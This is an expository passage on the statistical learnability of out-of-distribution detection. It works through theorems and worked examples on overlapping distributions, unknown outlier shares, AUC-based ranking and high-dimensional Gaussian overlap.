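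The same integral appears in both claims because of the linear condition. With one ID class and every detector available, the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both zero, so the straight line in the linear condition is also zero. The lowest risk at outlier share α therefore exceeds the line by exactly B(α), and a positive Bayes error at one outlier share guarantees excess risk at another. On the form, the best detector at α = ½ accepts the ring and has a risk of 1/52, all of it Bayes error. If that detector is kept as α approaches 1, its risk approaches 1/26 while the best possible risk approaches zero, so nearly all of its risk becomes excess.

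With several ID classes, the best mixed risk can be positive without a bulge. In the earlier example of the scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, with a low loss for flagging, the best mixed risk was 0.06(1−α). This is positive at every α below 1 but linear in α, so the excess can vanish even when α is unknown.

### One known pair and a known outlier share

A designer who knows both distributions and α can write down the best detector, the Bayes rule, without any training. It flags x when the likelihood ratio f_O(x)/f_I(x) is above (1−α)/α. An algorithm that always returns this rule has no excess risk at any sample size, even though the distributions overlap. If H doesn't contain the Bayes rule, the algorithm can return a rule in H whose risk is within 1/n of the lowest in H, so the excess risk still goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

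In the form example, the likelihood ratio of the ring is 1/26, so the Bayes rule accepts the ring until α exceeds 26/27. At α = 0.1 its risk is about 0.004, the lowest any detector can achieve. By Theorem 2, this pair of distributions is unlearnable when α can take any value, but it is trivially learnable once α is known.

The share of outliers matters even for detectors with low error rates. Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags about 590, of which only 95, or 16%, are AI-written. It wrongly flags 495 human essays and misses five AI-written ones, making 500 mistakes, while a detector that flagged nothing would make 100. If half of the essays are AI-written, it still makes 500 mistakes, but flagging nothing would make 5,000.

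### Detecting first and classifying second

With several ID classes, the best rule under 0-1 loss weights the density of each ID class by that class's share of test inputs, weights the outlier density by α, and picks the label, including "outlier", with the highest weighted density. A natural shortcut is to first decide whether an input is an outlier and then classify the inputs that pass. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when the ID and outlier supports are disjoint, a learner for detection and a learner for classification can be combined this way into a learner for the whole task.

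When outliers overlap the ID data, splitting the task into two stages can fail even if each stage is optimal for its own job. In their example, two equally likely ID classes and the outliers are all uniform on [0, 1], so at every point each class accounts for 0.3 of the inputs and the outliers for 0.4. The best rule flags every input as an outlier and has a risk of 0.6. The two-stage rule first compares the ID classes' combined share of 0.6 with the outliers' 0.4, so it accepts every input. It must then guess between the two classes, and it is right only 30% of the time, for a risk of 0.7.

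The difference of 0.1 is excess risk, even though the designer knows α and all the distributions. It arises because each stage minimises its own errors. A first stage that flagged everything would have been worse at detection but better for the whole task.

The two-stage rule's extra risk over the best rule grows with the number of classes. With K equally likely and indistinguishable classes, the best rule flags every input once α exceeds 1/(K+1), while the two-stage rule does so only once α exceeds ½. With ten classes and α = 0.4, the best rule has a risk of 0.6 and the two-stage rule has a risk of 0.94.

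### Three cases of knowledge about α

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish three cases, in which α is fixed and known to the learner, fixed but unknown, or free to take any value from 0 to 1. By their equivalence theorem, detection on realizable domains is learnable with α known if and only if it is learnable with α arbitrary. This holds for both uniform and non-uniform learnability.

A learner that works at every outlier share α also works when α is known, because it can ignore α. For the converse, suppose a learner can reach any positive risk at one known α, and we want a detector whose mixed risk is at most ε at every outlier share. We run the learner until its mixed risk is at most ε·min(α, 1−α). (The published proof divides ε by the minimum where it should multiply.) The ID part of that risk, (1−α)R^in, cannot exceed the total, so R^in is at most ε. The same argument bounds R^out by ε, so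 any weighted average of the two is also at most ε. For example, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the learner must reach a mixed risk of 0.005. The task with a fixed but unknown α is no easier than with a known α and no harder than with an arbitrary one, so all three cases are equivalent.

This proof needs realizability because the learner must be able to make its mixed risk arbitrarily low, which overlap prevents. Garov and Chaudhuri state in Proposition 2 that a domain space containing an overlapping domain is not realizable in any hypothesis space. They prove this with the Bayes error formula, by which every detector's risk is at least B(α) > 0. They write of overlapping supports, as in their account of the 2022 theorem, but the proof requires overlap in the exact sense.

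Knowing α therefore matters under overlap, as the form example showed. But a fixed, unknown α is no easier than an arbitrary one for a learner that sees only ID data.

The difference between a fixed and a changing α matters only if the detector can learn from test inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest estimating α from a batch of them. On the form, 25 out of 26 outliers are recognisable letters, so multiplying the share of such letters in the batch by 26/25 gives an estimate of α. That estimate remains valid for later batches only if α is fixed. Even an exact value of α may not be enough when the outlier distribution is unknown.

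### How large the excess must be

With one ID class, 0-1 loss and every measurable detector available, the size of the unavoidable excess follows from the definitions. Take any detector h. Its mixed risk is a straight line in α, and B(α) is the lowest value that any such line reaches at each α. The lowest envelope of a family of straight lines is concave, meaning that it never dips below a chord between two of its points. The excess, R^α(h) − B(α), is a straight line minus a concave function, so it is convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Since B(0) = B(1) = 0,

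sup over α of [R^α(h) − B(α)] = max(R^in(h), R^out(h)).

In a prior-unknown space, α never equals 1, but as α approaches 1 the excess approaches the value it would have at α = 1. The detector's worst-case excess is therefore the larger of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate.

Write V for the overlap mass. The two error rates of any detector add up to at least V, so the larger one is at least V/2. The detector that flags x whenever f_O(x) exceeds f_I(x) has error rates that add up to exactly V, so neither exceeds V. It follows that

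V/2 ≤ smallest worst-case excess ≤ V.

The same bounds apply to a learner's error rates averaged over training samples, since those averages also add up to at least V.

Both limits can be reached. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, flagging half of the shared stretch gave a worst-case excess of V/2. In the form example, the detector must accept or flag the ring as a whole. Accepting it gives a worst-case excess of 1/26, which equals V, and flagging it gives 1.

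Flagging at random can do slightly better. A detector that flags the ring with probability 1/27 has a false-alarm rate of 1/27 and a miss rate of (26/27)/26, which is also 1/27. The Bayes error also peaks at 1/27, when α = 26/27. These values match because, by the minimax theorem, the smallest worst-case excess always equals the largest Bayes error over all outlier shares if detectors may flag at random. For a known pair, the excess from not knowing α is therefore at most the largest Bayes error, and it is negligible if that error is.

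The yes-or-no definition of learnability leaves out this number. A designer who can tolerate an excess of 0.01 can meet that target whenever the overlap mass is at most 0.01, but not when it is above 0.02. Between those values, whether the target is attainable depends on the shapes of the distributions.

A small excess can still matter when outliers are rare. Suppose the overlap mass is 0.01 and a million inputs include 100 outliers. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 meets the bound, but it produces about 10,000 false alarms, far more than the 100 outliers it could catch. The upper bound also assumes that the designer knows both distributions. A learner with only ID samples cannot compute where f_O exceeds f_I, so its excess may be much larger than the overlap mass.

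## How much comes from demanding success against every outlier distribution?

So far, the learner could know both distributions and still fail, because it did not know the outlier share α. Now suppose it knows α but not the outlier distribution. If several are possible, the learner must use one detector for all of them, which creates excess risk even when it knows α.

### Outliers in one half of an interval

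Let ID inputs be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose the learner knows that α is ½. The outliers are uniform on either the left half or the right half of the interval. Their density on that half is 2, twice that of the ID inputs.

If the outliers are on the left, the best detector flags the left half and accepts the right half. It catches every outlier and wrongly flags half of the ID inputs, so its mixed risk is ¼, which is the Bayes error. If the outliers are on the right, the best detector does the opposite and also has a risk of ¼.

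| Detector | Risk if outliers are on the left | Risk if outliers are on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Flag everything | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Flag the left half | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| Flag the right half | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |

The average is ½ for every other detector too. If a detector flags a fraction a of the left half and a fraction b of the right half, its false-alarm rate is (a+b)/2. Its miss rate is 1−a if the outliers are on the left and 1−b if they are on the right. With α = ½, the two mixed risks are ½ + (b−a)/4 and ½ + (a−b)/4, so their average is ½.

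The Bayes error is ¼ in both cases, so the excess risk averages ¼ and must be at least ¼ in one of them. The training sample has the same distribution in both cases, so this bound holds at every sample size.

Knowing α does help if outliers are rare. When α is at most ⅓, ID inputs are at least as common as outliers even in the half that contains the outliers, so accepting everything is the best choice in both cases. Between ⅓ and ½, the smallest worst-case excess is (3α−1)/2, which peaks at ¼ when α = ½. Above ½, it is (1−α)/2.

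The problem gets worse when the outliers are more concentrated. Divide the interval into k equal pieces, and let the outliers be uniform on one of them, again with α = ½. The overlap mass is 1/k, and the best detector for that case flags only that piece, with a risk of 1/(2k). But averaged over the k cases, the outliers are uniform on the whole interval, so every detector has an average risk of ½. Every detector therefore has an excess risk of at least ½ − 1/(2k) in at least one case.

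With 100 pieces, the overlap mass is 0.01 and the Bayes error is 0.005, but the worst-case excess is at least 0.495. For a known pair of distributions, the smallest worst-case excess was never more than the overlap mass. That limit no longer holds when the outlier distribution is unknown, and the excess here grows as the overlap shrinks. This kind of failure can also occur without overlap, since Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar bound for disjoint supports.

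### The order of the quantifiers

The definition of learnability has the following logical form:

there exist A and ε(n) → 0 such that, for every domain D, the expected excess of A on D is at most ε(n).

The definition of learnability fixes the learner before the domain, so the same learner has to work for every outlier distribution in the space. If the learner could be chosen after the domain, the requirement would be trivial, because each domain could have its own learner that ignores the data and always returns the best classifier for that domain.

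A more informative variant fixes the outlier distribution and α first, and then asks for one learner that works for every ID distribution. With one ID class and 0-1 loss, the learner can choose the rule h in H that minimises

(1−α) × (share of training inputs that h flags) + α R^out(h).

The designer knows D_O, so the second term needs no data and only the false-alarm rate has to be estimated. If H has finite VC dimension, a standard result of learning theory shows that the largest estimation error over H shrinks at a rate that does not depend on D_I. The excess risk is at most 2(1−α) times that error, so it goes to zero uniformly, even if the two distributions overlap.

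| Fixed before the learner is chosen | Free to vary | Learnable under overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| D_I, D_O and α | Nothing | Yes, without any data |
| D_O and α | D_I | Yes, if H has finite VC dimension |
| D_I and D_O | α | Not in general (two overlapping intervals) |
| D_I and α | D_O | Not in general (outliers in one half) |

When the designer knows α and uses such an H, the impossibility therefore comes entirely from requiring success against more than one outlier distribution.

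Detection must still succeed against every possible outlier distribution when the number of ID distributions is limited. Fang and colleagues study prior-unknown spaces with finitely many ID distributions, because researchers build detectors from a limited number of datasets. They prove that if the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable in such a space exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each ID distribution and every ε > 0, H must contain a single rule whose ID risk and OOD risk are both within ε of their lowest values for every possible outlier distribution. This extends the linear condition from one pair of distributions to all the pairs that share an ID distribution.

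When the outliers lie in one half of the interval, compatibility fails whichever half it is, because the outliers overlap the training distribution and α is unknown. Even if we fix α at ½ and require only a low mixed risk, no single rule works in both cases, because the best rules for the two cases disagree on every input.

### Letting the sample size depend on the domain

Garov and Chaudhuri define non-uniform learnability, which lets the learner draw more ID inputs on difficult domains. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if a single algorithm meets the following requirement for every domain in the space and every ε and δ between 0 and ½. The algorithm may draw any number of ID inputs, but it must stop with probability 1 and return a rule whose risk is, with probability at least 1−δ, within ε of the lowest in H. Uniform learnability adds a limit on the number of draws that depends only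 on ε and δ.

Their "no free lunch" theorem describes a failure that the extra freedom can fix. Suppose we choose 200 of 300 numbers at random to be the ID inputs, all equally likely, and let the outliers be uniform on the other 100. A learner that may draw only 100 ID inputs sees at most 100 of the ID numbers, and it cannot tell the remaining 100 or more from the outliers. Its expected risk is therefore at least min(α, (1−α)/2), or ¼ at α = ½, although a perfect detector exists.

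After 1,000 draws from the same distribution, a detector that flags every number it has not seen would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% and miss no outliers. To defeat a learner with 1,000 draws, we would have to rebuild the example with 3,000 numbers. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is not uniformly learnable in any domain space that allows this construction at every size. But detection in each domain in the construction becomes easy with enough data.

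More data has no such effect when the outliers are in an unknown half of the interval. Any detector's excess risks in the two cases add up to exactly ½. Suppose that a learner met the non-uniform requirement with ε = δ = 0.2. In each case, its detector would have an excess risk of at most 0.2 with probability at least 0.8. The training data have the same distribution in both cases, so the detector does too. With probability at least 0.6, it would therefore have an excess risk of at most 0.2 in both cases, for a total of at most 0.4. This contradicts the total of ½, however much data the learner has.

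In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, knowing α is enough for learning to succeed. Without α, learning also fails non-uniformly, because the worst-case excess risk stays at least half the overlap mass however much data the learner has. In both examples, even a learner that knew D_I exactly would fail.

### No detector works against all outliers

Two other results construct outliers to defeat a given score or detector. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats detection as a statistical test that computes a score for a single input and flags the input if the score falls in a rejection region. The paper proves that for any such score, even one that uses exact knowledge of D_I, there is an outlier distribution different from D_I for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate whatever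 the rejection region, so the test does no better than flagging inputs at random.

The proof shifts probability among inputs that share a score, which keeps the distribution of scores the same. It therefore requires that many inputs share scores, and it fails if the score gives every input a different value.

One of their examples uses a bell-shaped distribution in the plane, centred at the origin, with its density as the score. They produce each outlier by drawing a point from this distribution and flipping the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. All outliers then fall in the two quadrants where the signs agree, and their density there is twice the ID density. The flip keeps a point's distance from the origin, and so its density score, the same. At α = ½, every detector based on this score has a risk of ½, while flagging the two quadrants gives a risk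 of ¼. This is a two-dimensional version of the interval example.

In another example, Zhang and colleagues move every point onto a diagonal line while preserving its distance from the origin. The line has probability zero under D_I, so the distributions do not overlap, and a detector that flags exactly the points on the line makes no mistakes. The density score still does no better than chance. This failure comes from the score, since no input is ambiguous.

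Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a simpler result alongside a new detection method, which looks for regular patterns in a network's gradients. They show that for any detector and any ID distribution, there is an outlier distribution against which the detector does no better than guessing. If the detector flags the set F and α = ½, its risk is

½ (1 + D_I(F) − D_O(F)).

The theorem only requires outliers that fall in F no more often than ID inputs do, so it allows the trivial choice of outliers distributed exactly like the ID data. No detector can then beat guessing, so the entire risk of ½ is Bayes error and the excess risk is zero. The theorem therefore holds even for the best possible detector, and by itself it doesn't show that a learner could have done better. Zhang and colleagues rule out identical distributions, but their general construction still allows outliers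 almost identical to the ID data. Their two examples are more convincing because much better detectors exist for them.

With a different choice of outliers, the GradPCA argument also applies to excess risk. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and D_I is continuous. Among the inputs the detector accepts, choose a region with an ID probability of 0.01, and let the outliers follow D_I restricted to that region. The detector misses all of them, so its risk at α = ½ is 0.525. A detector that flagged only that region would have a risk of 0.005, so the excess is 0.52.

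This adversary still chooses the outliers after seeing the detector. The example with 100 pieces avoids that objection, because its list of outlier distributions is fixed in advance and every detector does badly on at least one of them.

The same obstacle appears in selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer if it is uncertain or the input is an outlier. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, show that the best strategy uses the likelihood ratio of the ID and outlier distributions, and that no learner can achieve a distribution-free PAC guarantee from ID data alone. As a remedy, they add an unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers to the training data. This works well in the interval example. At α = ½, three quarters of the mixture falls in the half that contains the outliers, so with just 20 unlabelled inputs, picking the half where more of them fall identifies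 the outliers' half more than 98% of the time.

Seleznova and colleagues instead define an outlier as any input outside the support of D_I, so the ideal detector no longer depends on an outlier distribution. They argue that the source of an input does not affect a network's prediction for it, and so should not decide whether the input counts as an outlier. This definition suits a designer who only wants to know whether the network can handle an input, but it doesn't help one who needs to separate two overlapping sources. In the interval example, the ideal detector under this definition accepts every input, including all those from the outlier distribution.

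### Averaging instead of assuming the worst

Garov and Chaudhuri object to the worst-case definition because real outliers do not usually come from an adversary who has studied the detector. They point out that nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular method, and suggest judging a learner by its average risk over domains. They hypothesize that this would yield more positive results, but they leave it as a direction for research and prove no theorem about it.

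However, the failure in the interval example does not require an adversary. If a fair coin decides which half contains the outliers, every detector has an average risk of ½, which is ¼ higher than the risk of the best detector for the chosen half. The benefit of averaging over the possible outlier distributions depends on the probabilities assigned to them.

Let π be a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible outlier distributions Q, and let Q̄ be their mean, which gives each event its average probability under π. For a fixed detector, the miss rate is the probability that Q gives to the set of accepted inputs. Averaging the miss rates over π therefore gives the miss rate under Q̄. If R_Q is the mixed risk when the outliers follow Q, then

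∫ R_Q(h) dπ(Q) = (1−α) R^in(h) + α R^out_Q̄(h),

where R^out_Q̄ is the OOD risk under Q̄. Averaging thus replaces the unknown outlier distribution with a single known one. The earlier argument for a fixed D_O then applies, and a learner can approach the lowest average risk in H if H has finite VC dimension.

The prior may also depend on the ID distribution. For example, a designer may expect letters among digits, and road signs among photographs of cars. The learner then needs the mean outlier distribution for its particular ID distribution, which the training data help to identify. If α also varies, we replace it with its average and weight each Q by its outlier share as well as its prior probability.

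This makes detection learnable only because it changes the standard of comparison. The learner is now compared with the best single detector for the whole prior, not with the best detector for each outlier distribution. Under the fair coin, Q̄ is uniform on [0, 1] and identical to D_I. All detectors then have the same average risk, so learning is trivially possible but doesn't lower that risk. The average excess risk over the best detector for each half is still ¼. In general, when every detector is available, this average excess cannot fall below the Bayes error for Q̄ minus the average Bayes error for the individual Qs.

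A more informative prior gives a more useful detector. Suppose the designer believes the outliers are on the left with probability 0.9. At α = ½, the best detector flags the left half, and its average risk is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30, only 0.05 above the Bayes error. But if outliers are actually on the right 90% of the time, which the designer cannot learn from ID data, the same detector has an average risk of 0.70, which is worse than guessing.

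Some methods already use a reference model as a stand-in for the unknown outliers. They flag an input when its density under a model of the ID data is low relative to its density under the reference model. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, unify such methods in an "OOD proxy framework" and defend the likelihood ratio as a principled approach. Zhang and colleagues list several reference models from earlier work, including a model trained on perturbed training images, a general image compressor and a model of a broad image collection. A likelihood ratio is optimal if its reference matches the real outliers, but it loses detection power against other outliers. Choosing the reference therefore plays the same role as choosing Q̄.

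Zhang and colleagues also show that a better model of the ID data does not always give a better detector. They used the output of an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the ID data, so that they knew the true density. They then trained a second model briefly on 40,000 of the generated images. With celebrity faces as outliers, the true density had an AUC of 0.96, and the less accurate second model's density had an AUC of 0.98. The second model's errors happened to lower the scores of faces more than those of ID images, but the same errors could have made detection worse with other outliers.

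A designer who doesn't want to commit to a prior can instead restrict the family of outlier distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove guarantees for several families, such as outliers that keep a minimum distance from all ID inputs, but in each of these families the outlier and ID supports are disjoint. When the supports overlap, it is enough to bound the outlier density relative to the ID density. If the outlier density is never more than M times the ID density, and α is at most 1/(1+M), then a detector that accepts every input has no excess risk for any distribution in the family, although it never flags an outlier. With M = 2, this gives the threshold of ⅓ from the interval example.

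## Does measuring detection by ranking quality avoid the problem?

Many detectors produce a score and leave the choice of threshold to the user. Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUC, the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, uses AUC as its primary metric. If x comes from D_I and x′ comes independently from D_O, the AUC of a score r is

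AUC(r) = P(r(x) > r(x′)) + ½ P(r(x) = r(x′)).

AUC is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of outliers caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. A score that separates outliers from normal inputs perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a score that gives every input the same value has an AUC of ½.

The AUC formula contains neither a threshold nor the outlier share α, so using AUC removes the conflict over α, but learning is still impossible when the outlier distribution is unknown.

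### No outlier share and no threshold

Fang and colleagues define learnability under AUC much as they do for risk. The learner chooses a scoring function from a set called the ranking space. Its shortfall is the gap between the highest AUC achievable in that space and its own AUC. The expected shortfall must go to zero as the ID sample grows, at a single rate that holds for every domain.

The two overlapping intervals are learnable in this sense. Outliers lie above the ID inputs except in a shared stretch of length v, so a score that ranks smaller numbers higher can make a mistake only when the ID input and the outlier being compared both fall there. This happens with probability v². The two distributions are identical within the stretch, so any ranking is right half the time there. The score's AUC is therefore 1 − v²/2, or 0.98 for v = 0.2, which is the highest possible. The same score is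 best at every α.

Detection is learnable under AUC for any single known pair of distributions, because an algorithm can return a ranking whose AUC is within 1/n of the best. More generally, adding every possible proportion of outliers to a domain space does not change whether detection is learnable under AUC (Fang et al., Theorem 1).

AUC lets researchers postpone the choice of threshold, as Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl point out in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), but a user who has to flag inputs must still choose one. In the interval example, the best threshold still depends on α, so the excess risk remains even with the optimal ranking.

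### Outliers in one half, ranked

In the earlier example, the outliers lie in an unknown half of the ID interval. If they are on the left, the best ranking puts the right half above the left. Half of the ID inputs then score above every outlier, and the other half are ranked against the outliers no better than chance, so the AUC is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

| Ranking | AUC if outliers are on the left | AUC if outliers are on the right | Average |
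|---|---|---|---|
| Right half above left half | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |
| Left half above right half | ¼ | ¾ | ½ |
| All inputs tied | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Every other ranking also has an average AUC of ½ across the two cases. For a fixed ranking, this average equals its AUC against an even mixture of the two outlier distributions. That mixture is uniform on [0, 1], like the ID inputs, so an outlier drawn from it is as likely to score above an ID input as below it. Any ranking therefore has an AUC of ½ or less in at least one case, even though the best possible AUC there is ¾. More training data cannot help, just as it cannot when detection is measured by risk.

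Under risk, a learner that knew outliers were rare could accept every input and have no excess risk. This strategy does not work under AUC, because AUC does not depend on α. Detection can therefore be learnable under risk but not under AUC, and the reverse is also possible.

### The best ranking depends on the outliers

For a known pair of distributions, ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio f_I/f_O gives the highest AUC. For any two inputs x and x′, placing x above x′ contributes f_I(x)f_O(x′) to the AUC, and placing x′ above x contributes f_I(x′)f_O(x). The contribution is larger when the input with the larger ratio is placed higher, so ranking all inputs by this ratio makes the best choice for every pair at once.

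The likelihood ratio is also optimal in the stronger sense that it catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the likelihood ratio therefore also minimises another common benchmark metric, the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of outliers. Switching to that metric would not remove the dependence on f_O, which the learner never sees.

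Overlap limits even the best ranking. *Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) expresses the highest possible AUC through a total variation distance. In the present notation, it is

½ + ½ TV(D_I × D_O, D_O × D_I),

where the products describe an independent ID input and outlier, listed in either order. This distance is at least TV(D_I, D_O), because swapping the order changes the distribution of the first input from D_I to D_O. It is at most 1 − V², where V is the overlap mass, because both inputs can fall in the overlap. It follows that

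1 − V/2 ≤ highest possible AUC ≤ 1 − V²/2.

The intervals reach the upper limit, and the outliers in one half, with V = ½, reach the lower limit. An AUC of 1 is possible only if the outliers don't overlap the training distribution.

### The linear condition for AUC

For a fixed ID distribution, let M(D_O) be the highest AUC in the ranking space against the outlier distribution D_O. The linear condition for AUC, Condition 2 in the journal version, compares two outlier distributions D_O and D_O′ that occur with the same ID distribution. It requires that for every weight w from 0 up to, but not including, 1,

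M(wD_O + (1−w)D_O′) = w M(D_O) + (1−w) M(D_O′).

The weight w sets the proportions of the two kinds of outliers in the mixture, not the share of outliers among test inputs. The left side can never exceed the right, because no ranking scores above M(D_O) against D_O or above M(D_O′) against D_O′. The left side is smaller when no single ranking is best against both kinds of outliers.

By Theorem 3, the condition holds wherever detection is learnable under AUC. Let a_n and b_n be the learner's expected AUC against D_O and D_O′ after n training examples. The training sample has the same distribution in both cases, so the learner's expected AUC against the mixture is the weighted average of the two, and

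w a_n + (1−w) b_n ≤ M(wD_O + (1−w)D_O′) ≤ w M(D_O) + (1−w) M(D_O′).

If the learner succeeds, a_n approaches M(D_O) and b_n approaches M(D_O′). The left end then approaches the right end, so the quantity between them must equal the right end.

The two sequences may converge at different speeds, so letting the sample size depend on the domain does not help. The inequality also shows that if the two sides of the condition differ by G, the learner's shortfall is at least G against one of the two outlier distributions. With the outliers in one half and w = ½, the sides are ½ and ¾, so G is ¼.

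### Overlap in different places

Lemma 2 gives a case in which overlap breaks the condition. Let P be the region where D_I overlaps D_O, and P′ the region where it overlaps D_O′. Suppose that the ranking space does as well against each outlier distribution as the set of all rankings, and that

D_I(P ∩ P′) < min(D_I(P), D_I(P′)).

Then Condition 2 fails, and detection is not learnable under AUC.

The inequality means that each region contains some ID probability that lies outside the other. Suppose an input x lies in P but not P′, and an input x′ lies in P′ but not P. Outliers from D_O can occur at x but not at x′, so the best ranking against D_O puts x′ above x. The best ranking against D_O′ puts x above x′. No ranking can do both, and such pairs have positive probability, so every ranking loses some quality against the mixture.

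The lemma requires two outlier distributions that overlap the ID data in different places, although Fang and colleagues summarise it as if one overlapping domain were enough. The single pair of intervals shows that one overlapping domain does not always prevent learning.

Bell curves give an example where the regions coincide. Let ID inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1, and let outliers follow the same curve centred at some m. Both curves are positive everywhere, so the overlap region is the whole line for every m, and Lemma 2 does not apply. If every possible m is positive, f_I/f_O always falls as x grows. Ranking smaller numbers above larger ones is then best against every outlier distribution in the family, so detection is learnable under AUC despite the overlap.

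If m can be either 2 or −2, learning fails again. The best AUC against each is about 0.92, but the two best rankings are opposites. The best ranking against an even mixture of the two ranks numbers higher the closer they are to 0, and its AUC is about 0.86 in both cases. No ranking does better than that in both cases. Lemma 2 therefore does not cover every failure under overlap. Whether learning fails depends on whether the likelihood ratios order the inputs in the same way.

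Theorem 6 is the AUC counterpart of the impossibility theorem for the total space. No learner succeeds under AUC on all domains if the ranking space contains one score that places some input x above another input x′ and one that places x′ above x. In the proof, an ID input is x or x′ with probability ½ each, and the outliers are always x in one domain and always x′ in the other. This is the example of the two halves with each half shrunk to a point, and the best AUC is again ¾ in both domains. The proof for risk used identical ID and outlier distributions, which would not work here because every ranking would then have an AUC of ½ and a shortfall of zero.

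Theorem 19 applies the same idea to neural networks and to the softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores. In one case every outlier is x, and in the other every outlier is x′. Both inputs have positive probability under a discrete ID distribution. The ranking space must be "separate", meaning that for every input, some score ranks it strictly below all others. Fang and colleagues show that networks have this property on bounded inputs if the layers do not narrow before a hidden layer at least twice as wide as the input. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, that layer needs at least 1,568 units.

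If x has ID probability p, the best score places x last and has an AUC of 1 − p/2 when all outliers are x. A separate space contains such a score for x and another for x′, so Lemma 2 applies. The shortfall may be tiny. If x and x′ each have an ID probability of one in a million, tying them for last place lowers the AUC by only half a millionth below the best in either case. The shortfall is large when there are many candidates. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ID pictures, and every outlier is the same unknown one of them. The best AUC is then 0.995, but every ranking averages ½ over the 100 cases.

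### Why the results for AUC are weaker

Under risk, two trivial rules were enough to prove that networks fail. Their counterpart under AUC is a score that gives every input the same value, but its AUC is ½, so it can't be used to prove failure. Lemma 2 instead requires the ranking space to contain nearly optimal scores for two different outlier distributions. A separate ranking space is guaranteed to meet this requirement when each outlier distribution is a single point, but not in general.

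The linear condition for AUC is also further from being sufficient. Under risk, the compatibility condition determines whether detection is learnable for finitely many ID distributions, but Fang and colleagues have no matching result for AUC. They suggest that a full characterisation would need a new condition that also involves the ID distribution, since Condition 2 compares outlier distributions only with one another.

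They also give the reason that perfect classification does not imply a perfect AUC. This is not true of a detector that classifies by thresholding the same score that the AUC ranks. If some threshold gives no false alarms and no misses, ID inputs score above outliers with probability 1, so the AUC is 1.

Fang and colleagues also prove some positive results for AUC, but these assume that some ranking attains an AUC of 1 on every domain, which excludes overlap. The bell curves with positive m show that learning under overlap is sometimes possible, but no theorem yet identifies all such cases.

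### Reading a benchmark score

A benchmark AUC measures a score's performance only against the outliers in that benchmark. In the example of the two halves, a score that reaches ¾ on one side has an AUC of only ¼ on the other. Any score that rarely produces ties can fail similarly, however well it does on a benchmark. If the outliers are distributed like the half of ID inputs that the score ranks highest, as when a forger copies only the neatest digits, the score's AUC is ¼, while the best ranking for those outliers reaches ¾.

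Real outliers need not be so difficult, and there is some evidence that success on one benchmark carries over to others. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on outliers similar to the ID data and on very different ones. The two orderings of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on faces, where 1 means identical orderings, so a method that did well on one kind of outlier tended to do well on the other. This supports generalisation across the kinds of outliers that researchers choose for benchmarks, but not across all possible outliers.

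A high AUC may also reflect a difference unrelated to the intended outliers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of disturbances that occur while a program controls a simulated system. On undisturbed runs of a spacecraft-landing task, one detector had an AUC of 0.812 when the later time steps were labeled as outliers, because its score changed over time. The benchmark therefore relies mainly on a version of AUC that compares inputs from matching times.

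Škvára and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare anomaly detectors only if they have representative examples of the anomalies. They call this result disturbing, because anyone who has such examples could often use them for training instead.

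## Do in-distribution and outlier inputs overlap in high dimensions?

The impossibility theorems apply whenever both densities are positive on some region, however improbable that region is. The harm can still be small, because for a known pair of distributions with one ID class, not knowing α adds at most the overlap mass to the risk. For real images, then, both the existence of overlap and the size of the overlap mass matter. In high dimensions, two distributions can overlap everywhere with almost no overlap mass. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable when the outlier images clearly differ from the ID images in subject and style.

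### Many small differences add up

Suppose ID inputs follow the d-dimensional standard normal distribution, N(0, I), and outliers follow the same distribution shifted by a vector μ, N(μ, I). Both densities are positive everywhere, so the distributions overlap for any d and μ.

The logarithm of f_O(x)/f_I(x) is μ·x − ‖μ‖²/2, so the ratio depends only on how far x lies in the direction of μ. Along that direction the inputs follow two ordinary bell curves whose centres are ‖μ‖ apart. The curves cross halfway, and the overlap mass consists of the two tails beyond the crossing:

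V = 2Φ(−‖μ‖/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below z.

Let the shift be 0.1 in every coordinate, so that ‖μ‖ = 0.1√d. One coordinate on its own is almost useless for detection, with an overlap mass of 0.96, but the differences add up:

| Dimension d | ‖μ‖ | Overlap mass, independent coordinates | Overlap mass, correlation of 0.01 between any two coordinates |
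|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3,072 (a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels) | 5.54 | 0.006 | 0.62 |

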